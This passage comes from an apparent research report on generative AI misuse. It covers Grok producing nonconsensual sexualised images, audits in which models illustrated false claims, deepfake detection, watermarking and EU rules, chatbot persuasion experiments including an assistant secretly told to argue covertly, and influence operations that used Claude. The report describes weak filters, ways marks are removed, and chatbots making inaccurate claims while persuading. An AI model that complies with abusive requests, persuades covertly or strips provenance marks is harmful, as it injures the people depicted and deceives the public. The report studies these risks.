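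According to Conger and colleagues, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison exaggerates the gap in harm, since a pornographic video is usually worse than a picture of someone edited into a bikini, but it shows how much effort the older process required. Grok also did not replace the apps. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, stresses that AI-generated sexual images are a much wider problem on the platform, and adds that X blocked research into it by AlgorithmWatch, Marsh's employer.

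Grok made deepfakes easier to make mainly through its distribution and weak safeguards, not unusual technical ability. After X announced its restrictions, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often stating that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in one round and 29 of 43 in another. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, since a company can block requests that its model could easily fulfil.

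Safeguards for photo editing are harder to design than a list of forbidden words. Fontana and colleagues found that three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined at least two kinds of change, such as clothing and pose. Some users also supplied a second picture showing what the target should wear. A filter that checks only the latest instruction can miss the combined effect of a series of edits.

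The European Union has since banned some of these systems. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers child sexual abuse material and realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. It applies to any system made to produce such material, and to a general product if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

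The second condition could cover a product like Grok, but the ban would probably miss many of the images in the Center's estimate, because an edit that puts an adult in a bikini may not show intimate parts or a sexual act. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition more than it needed to enforce its existing rules. App stores and advertising also matter, and on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

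### False news on request

Besides sexual images, another test of a product's safeguards is whether it will illustrate a false political claim. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 with 20 false claims that had circulated online. Sora produced realistic videos supporting 16 of them (80%). In December NewsGuard gave 30 false claims to Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, which people can use through Gemini, and it illustrated all 30.

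Image generators complied less often in an earlier audit. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested 40 election disinformation prompts on each of four generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT. The tools produced the requested image in 41% of the 160 tests. Midjourney, a specialised generator, did so in 65% of its 40 tests.

These rates do not form a trend, because the audits used different claims and media. Sora was tested on only 20 prompts, so its true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. Developers also change their filters often, so a result from late 2025 may not hold for the same product a year later. More importantly, none of the three audits gave the same prompts to a freely downloadable model with no filters, so they measured how often each product complied but not how much it added to what a propagandist could already make.

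### Recognising a fake

People are poor at spotting synthetic media even when an experimenter asks them to look for it. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, with a margin of error from 49% to 62%, so the result is compatible with guessing (50%). Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, though the margins are too wide to rank the three. Training, warnings about typical flaws and other aids raised overall accuracy to about 65%.

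Most of those experiments used generators that are now old, so people may well do worse today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The clones came from a specialised generator, so a general-purpose model was not necessary to fool most listeners, and it might not have added anything for a short recording.

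Software does better than people on familiar fakes but does poorly on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated on social media and other sites in 2024. Open-source detectors that had done well on older academic collections scored 45% to 50% lower on this material. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones.

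Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real clips. It catches 900 fakes but also flags 9,900 real clips, so only about 8% of the flagged clips are fake. Fontana and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their model missed few of the abusive conversations in a validation sample, but 42% of the conversations it flagged did not qualify as abusive. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a real person.

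### Whether video persuades more than text

Even when people cannot recognise a fake video, it may not be much more persuasive than a false article. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed about 7,600 Americans persuasive video clips, transcripts of them or neither. People who watched the video were more likely to believe that the events in it had happened than those who read the transcript. But the video's extra effect on their attitudes and intentions was much smaller.

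The clips in that study were not deepfakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested fabricated scandals about a politician on more than 5,700 Americans. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed it, but text and audio versions of the same scandals were about as credible. So for a campaign trying to change political opinions, a general-purpose model's ability to write may matter more than its ability to make video.

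Video could still matter more when a deception depends on an event seeming real, such as a faked surrender or a call from a relative in trouble. Survey experiments that show people a single clip are also weak evidence of what happens when people see many fakes and begin to doubt real footage.

### Impersonation fraud

A fraudster only has to pass as somebody else long enough to receive a payment, without changing anyone's politics. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put reported losses from all internet crime at nearly $21 billion in 2025. About 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of roughly $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Quoting the $21 billion figure as the cost of deepfakes would therefore overstate it more than twentyfold.

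The smaller number does not measure the cost of deepfakes either. It leaves out losses where the victim never realised that a voice was synthetic, and it may include complaints that mention AI only because a model wrote the messages. The FBI's figures also do not show how much of the money criminals would have stolen anyway. Telephone scams worked before voice cloning, and many still need only a plausible story.

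Advertising lets fraudsters reach far more people than individual calls do. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) described millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that had generated billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-made or altered footage in which public figures appeared to have profited from an investment. The Commission did not say what share of the advertisements used AI, and Meta can still contest the findings. Many of the remedies the Commission proposed, such as verifying who pays for an advertisement and sharing warnings with banks, do not involve recognising fakes.

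A general-purpose model probably adds most to scams that require a long conversation. For a 20-second advertisement, it is likely to add little to what a voice cloner and a competent writer can already do.

### Marking what AI makes

Neither people nor detectors reliably recognise fakes, so developers have begun to mark their products' output as it is generated. DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, a hidden signal that software can read, from labelling, a notice that people can see.

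Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, and the best-known standard for it is C2PA. It works in four steps:

1. The generator writes a short record saying which system made the file, and when.
2. It computes a code from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.
3. It signs the record and the code with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. A viewer's software uses the company's public key to check that the signature is genuine and the contents still match.

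The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record is still easy to lose. Mondaq explains that metadata can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads a file. Taking a screenshot has the same effect. Even when the signature is intact and valid, it shows who signed the file, not whether the scene in it is true.

A watermark is part of the content itself. For a picture, the generator follows a secret pattern to change many pixels by amounts too small to see. A detector then uses the same pattern to test whether the picture matches it more closely than would be likely by chance. The watermark can survive copying and moderate compression, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another generator can destroy it.

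Text is harder to watermark than images because it has no pixels to adjust subtly. One method secretly divides the possible next words into two halves and makes the model slightly favour one half. If 130 words in a 200-word article come from the favoured half, that is 30 more than expected by chance, or over four standard deviations, which is very unlikely in unmarked writing. In a 20-word post, the same bias gives 13 words instead of 10, which often happens by chance. Translating or rewording an article also removes much of the pattern. The short posts and translations typical of influence operations are therefore among the hardest text to watermark.

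Developers can also keep records of what their models generate. With fingerprinting, a company stores a compact code for each picture or recording its model generates and compares suspicious files against those codes. With logging, it keeps a record of the text its model wrote. PLMJ notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice treats both as supplements that are not sufficient on their own. According to Slaughter and May, the code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique currently meets the legal standard.

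All of these methods work only if the generator marks its output, and someone running an open-weight model can often switch off or remove the marking step. A missing mark therefore does not show that a picture is real, and if people come to expect marks on fakes, an unmarked fake may look more trustworthy. Each company's detector may also recognise only that company's marks. IPTC reports that the code's signatories must give the public a free way to check for their marks, and some companies are moving towards shared marks. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia, Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs among Google's partners on its transparency tools, which include the SynthID watermark.

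According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, EU law now requires companies that provide AI systems to add a machine-readable mark to synthetic audio, images, video and text. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Organisations that use AI professionally must also add a visible or audible label to deepfakes, even if they already carry a machine-readable mark. They must label published AI text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

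It is unclear whether the Act covers private individuals who make deepfakes, including political fakes made with a general assistant. Under the Commission's guidance, a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media falls outside the Act. But William Fry, a law firm, reports that this exception is narrow under the official guidelines and would not protect someone who shared a deepfake of a local politician to criticise that politician's decisions. These two positions are hard to reconcile. People and companies that only pass on somebody else's fake are encouraged, but not required, to preserve its marks.

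Labels also do not reduce the harm that deepfakes cause even when viewers know they are fake. Most people who saw Grok's images on X knew that Grok had made them, because Grok posted them in its public replies.

Most of the large developers have accepted the code. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic chose to apply its marks beyond the EU. xAI was not among the signatories. It must still obey the law, but has to show by other means that it does. National authorities will handle most enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform. Grok on X appears to meet both conditions.

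## How far can a conversation with a frontier model change what people think or do?

In experiments on policy questions, a chatbot that argues for a position typically moves people about nine points towards it on a 100-point scale, in under ten minutes. It can also get them to sign petitions. But both results come from studies that paid people to talk to the chatbot. When a chatbot worked its arguments into people's everyday chats for eight weeks, their opinions hardly changed.

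### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. About 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

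Hackenburg and colleagues changed the models, their training and their instructions to find out what mattered. The table shows how many points each change added, next to the effect measured without that change.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word AI-written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word AI-written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
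| Ten times as much computation in initial training (a prediction) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer refinement of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (companies' own models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

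Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training. When the researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same post-training, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 1.9, so size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size but differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from training a model with 100 times as much computation.

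The "second model" in the table is a reward model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

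A frontier model may therefore add little for an operator who has a free model and good data. The data would be hard to get, though, since the researchers paid thousands of people to report their opinions before and after talking. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also remained ahead, at 11.8 points. All these models are now old, so the ranking of the levers is probably a better guide to today's models than the exact figures.

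Personalisation had little effect, despite widespread concern about it. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, ideology and party, but no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the first two rows of the table. Sample size may explain the disagreement, because a smaller experiment can easily miss a three-point difference.

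Some of the change lasted. When the researchers contacted people again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

### More facts, and more false ones

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other instruction in the study did. Telling it to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques that political campaigners value: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences.

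Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of a model's persuasiveness to information density, the number of checkable factual claims it makes in a conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the different instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each extra claim. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions.

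This is still a correlation, and an instruction to use facts can also change other things about a conversation, such as its tone. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the same instruction with four newer models. In their first experiment, the instruction made little difference to how persuasive three of the models were, and it made the fourth, GPT-4.1, less persuasive. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who agreed with its position by 17.1 percentage points without the instruction and 12.7 with it.

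Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts more directly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence when they discussed Canada's 2025 election. A chatbot that could use facts raised the share of people who intended to vote for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 percentage points without facts. But the restriction made no clear difference to support for his rival, Mark Carney, or to voting intentions in a similar experiment in Poland. Facts seem to help a chatbot persuade, but not for every model or every cause.

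Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate 466,769 claims made by the chatbots, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

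False claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly rather than what persuades people. One large open-weight model was no more persuasive when told to make things up than when told to use real information. But the instruction to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims help persuade people.

Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they promoted right-leaning candidates. This happened across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, highlights this finding.

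### Voters and campaign advertisements

People are harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have rarely thought about. In the American part of Lin and colleagues' study, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The chatbot moved their preference by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. The effects reached double figures for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people probably had firm views.

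Lin and colleagues repeated the election experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
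| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so they overstate the effect of either one alone. For example, support for Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and what people tell a researcher about their vote may differ from how they actually vote.

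Even the American effects are larger than those of ordinary campaigning. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues compared the two more directly by testing chatbots and real advertisements in the same survey. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at public colleges, and others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

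On a second issue, opposition to a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 percentage points. A fault kept the video from playing, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. That study had found no significant difference between an older model, Claude 3.5, and human campaign material, which suggests that models have improved.

The comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, because they had more time. The median conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, while an advertisement makes its case in under a minute. However, an advertisement can interrupt people who would never have agreed to a conversation. A human canvasser would be a fairer comparison, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues included one. The results therefore show uplift over a video, not over a well-informed person having the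 same conversation.

Across two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, but the differences were modest. On the immigration question, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points and Grok 4 by 18.8. Grok 4 had set a high score on a difficult test of expert knowledge shortly before, so general ability did not determine the order, and a developer can't assume that its most capable model is its most persuasive.

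### From opinions to actions

Influence operations often aim to make people act, for example by voting, donating or protesting, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions in two experiments on 14,779 British adults. Frontier models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to get people to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The control group talked to an AI about something neutral.

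To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and submit the form. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led participants to give the organisation an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity.

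The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few combinations. A standard calculation puts the first between roughly −0.5 and 0.5 and the second between roughly −0.6 and 0.8, so a moderate relationship could still exist. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so they do not show that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether that person signs.

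The results for information are more convincing. Where participants said they had learned more, their opinions had changed more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they were no more likely to sign (−0.15). In the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. The strategy that raised it the most, by 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals, small initial commitments and a concrete plan for when and how to act.

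A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States. A candidate's chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by more than two points among that candidate's supporters, but had no significant effect on stated likelihood among the opponent's supporters.

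Tests that measure only attitudes can miss large changes in what people do. Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a cause at 95 out of 100, and 100 of them would sign a petition without encouragement. After a chatbot talks to all of them, average support is 96 and 300 people sign. An attitude test would record a one-point change and miss the 200 extra signatures. Such a test could also rank two models the wrong way round, scoring the one that informs people better above the one that is better at getting them to act.

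The results of the petition experiments may not carry over to harder decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, because signing a petition is quick and free. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be difficult to get people to have conversations like these with a model outside a paid survey.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, with web search, voice and image features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. After about four weeks of getting used to the new one, 3,160 people entered the experiment in August 2026.

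The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because few Americans have fixed views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They divided the participants into three groups at random:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of UBI, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation, whenever the subject fitted.
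- For 1,106 people, it had no such instructions.
- For 632 people, it also had no such instructions, but after eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a chatbot inside a survey.

The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across UBI. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics on everyone's home screen, which raised the final share to 60%. The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

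Eight weeks of the covert campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert campaign changed the share in favour of paying every adult $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is compatible with no change, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

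The models themselves were persuasive enough to change people's views in a separate test before launch. One conversation about universal basic income shifted them by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger optional model.

### Why low exposure is only part of the answer

One might expect the covert effect to be small simply because so many people never received the message. If the instructions affected only the 60% who met the topic, the average effect on those people was:

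**0.034 ÷ 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations**

This calculation assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on the other 40%, which is plausible because their assistant never mentioned UBI. It also assumes that the comparison groups did not hear the same arguments from their own assistant, and fewer than 1% did.

But the 60% includes everyone who saw any mention of UBI, even a hedged one. Velez and colleagues more strictly counted only people who received at least one argument for the assigned side. The secret instructions raised this share by 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives about 0.067, and their figure, from unrounded data, is 0.068. Its margin of error runs from zero to 0.136, so even the top of the range is well under half of 0.36.

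If receiving the covert message had moved people as much as the open conversation did, the whole group would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. It moved by less than a fifth of that. Low exposure therefore explains roughly a twofold difference, which leaves a further fivefold difference to explain.

For one thing, the covert messages were much shorter. The sentences that named UBI totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark in a chat about household bills also gives the user little reason to think carefully about UBI. Repetition did not make up for this. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to bring up UBI. The assistant tried to persuade the top third in more than twice as many conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved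 no further.

Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but someone in the covert group might have read the argument weeks earlier. If changes in opinion about UBI fade at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, an effect of 0.36 would fall to about 0.14 after a month. That is still twice 0.068, though the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different countries and issues. The effect was also larger among people in the covert group who had given the assistant an opening in the last day, but they may have differed from the rest of the group in other ways.

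Another experiment on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. Before the UBI study, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to stress social media's benefits for mental health or to be balanced. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared by nine. Covert persuasion can therefore work when people discuss the relevant subject with the assistant, but the researchers had to pay them to do so.

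A company could instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often, but users might notice, as they did when Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated chats in 2025. Even in Velez and colleagues' restrained version, people in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it less during the experiment.

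### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect of chatbots on a population depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. As a simple formula:

**change in the population = share reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts**

The table shows how many votes would be gained in a hypothetical election with 5 million voters if 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. It covers two cases: each conversation shifts support by 2 percentage points, close to the American results on presidential candidates, or by 20 points, close to the result for the open conversation on UBI.

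| Share of voters who have the conversation | Votes gained at 2 points | Votes gained at 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 60% | 24,000 | 240,000 |

Even a conversation that moves people by 20 points changes the overall result by less than a tenth of a percentage point if it reaches only 1% of voters. An advertisement that moved people by only half a point but reached 60% of voters would gain 6,000 votes if its effect lasted equally well. Still, if the 4,000 votes gained through the conversation all came from the opponent, the margin would change by 8,000, which could decide a very close race.

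The share reached is the least certain number in the formula. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Because these are shares of conversations, the share of users who raise the subject at least once during a campaign may be much higher. These users are likely to follow politics closely, and such people tend to be harder to persuade.

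Campaigns could also build their own chatbots, but it is difficult to get voters to start talking to them. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, which describes earlier experiments by Chen, Kalla and others, reports that this difficulty substantially limits the real-world impact of political chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that people might not sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

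### What the field experiment did not test

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy. Their evidence is good for the case they tested, in which a company quietly adds an instruction to a general assistant. But it covers only one issue, on which people's views should be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on more divisive questions, and Lin and colleagues' results support this, with a larger effect on psychedelic drugs than on Trump and Harris.

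Participants were paid and had to hold ten conversations a week, which probably gave the assistant more openings than it would have had otherwise, so the real effect would be even smaller. On the other hand, the consent form had told them that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. A determined company could also go further than the researchers did by training a model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it, choosing slanted sources for its answers, or continuing for years. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

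The largest gap concerns influence operations that use fake people. Velez and colleagues' assistant was openly artificial and had to wait for its user to bring up a suitable subject. A false persona on a social network is much less limited by a lack of opportunities, because it can join an argument about immigration that is already under way. But strangers can ignore it, and the platform can remove its account. An experiment with an assistant cannot show whether such a persona would have more or less influence overall.

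The experiment did not test companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A companion can start conversations, and its user may have confided in it for months. Greater trust might make its arguments more effective, but the evidence is thin. In the UBI study, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had also used the assistant for only about four weeks.

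## How have governments and firms used these models in real influence operations?

Governments, state media, advertising agencies and lone operators have used Claude or ChatGPT in covert influence operations. They used the models to write articles and posts, as well as software, staff contracts and reports to their superiors. Most known operations reached few real people. Those that reached more usually relied on a radio station, broadcaster or news outlet that already had an audience. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that make the models, which see only part of each operation.

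### How investigators rate reach

Investigators can rarely find out how many people an operation influenced, so they measure how far its message travelled. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed the six categories that OpenAI and Anthropic now use. A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry its content from where it was first planted to a new community, platform or medium.

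| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | A Polish operation in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | The Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon, with hundreds of accounts on three platforms that reacted only to one another |
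| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in January 2017 |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
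| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

Each rating describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was mostly confined to Instagram.

A high category does not guarantee a large effect. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo, who describes the scale as a measure of potential impact, still rates the episode Category Six because anyone who had discovered the plan beforehand would have needed to act urgently. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers should compare people's behaviour with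 what they would probably have done without the operation, rather than rely on visibility alone. None of the developers' reports makes that comparison.

The scale also underrates operations that don't need a large audience. For example, a persona that gained the trust of 20 judges might never be rated above Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes adding measures of one-to-one conversations with AI and of how well fake personas become part of a community.

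### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. It removed the accounts behind them between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Main target | Who ran it | What Claude mainly did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator linked to Wagner's former influence branch | Radio scripts, staff management, forged documents | Four |
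| Audiences on six continents | A French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote news articles | Two |
| Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | Built software for targeting voters and running fake accounts | Two |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's viewers | People supplying Russian state media | Articles, translations, captions | Not rated |
| Iran and foreign audiences | Staff of three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Manuals, personas, campaign plans | Three |
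| Rural Bangladesh | One supporter of the ousted Awami League | Invented news stories in batches | Three |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the exiled opposition group MEK | Impersonated an activist and profiled individuals | Two |
| Kenya | One operator who also marketed shops | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| The Muslim Brotherhood, Sudan and the United Nations (UN) | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Briefings, UN testimony, files on politicians | Three |

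#### The French agency's news sites

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and shared them.

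The agency used Claude to write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalism. It had Claude slant the same story in opposite directions for different audiences and add politics to nonpolitical stories. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists. The agency specified the same output format in every prompt so its software could publish the articles automatically.

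Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. Rewriting a news story is a common request, and a single article contains little evidence that it is meant for a network of 70 fake newspapers.

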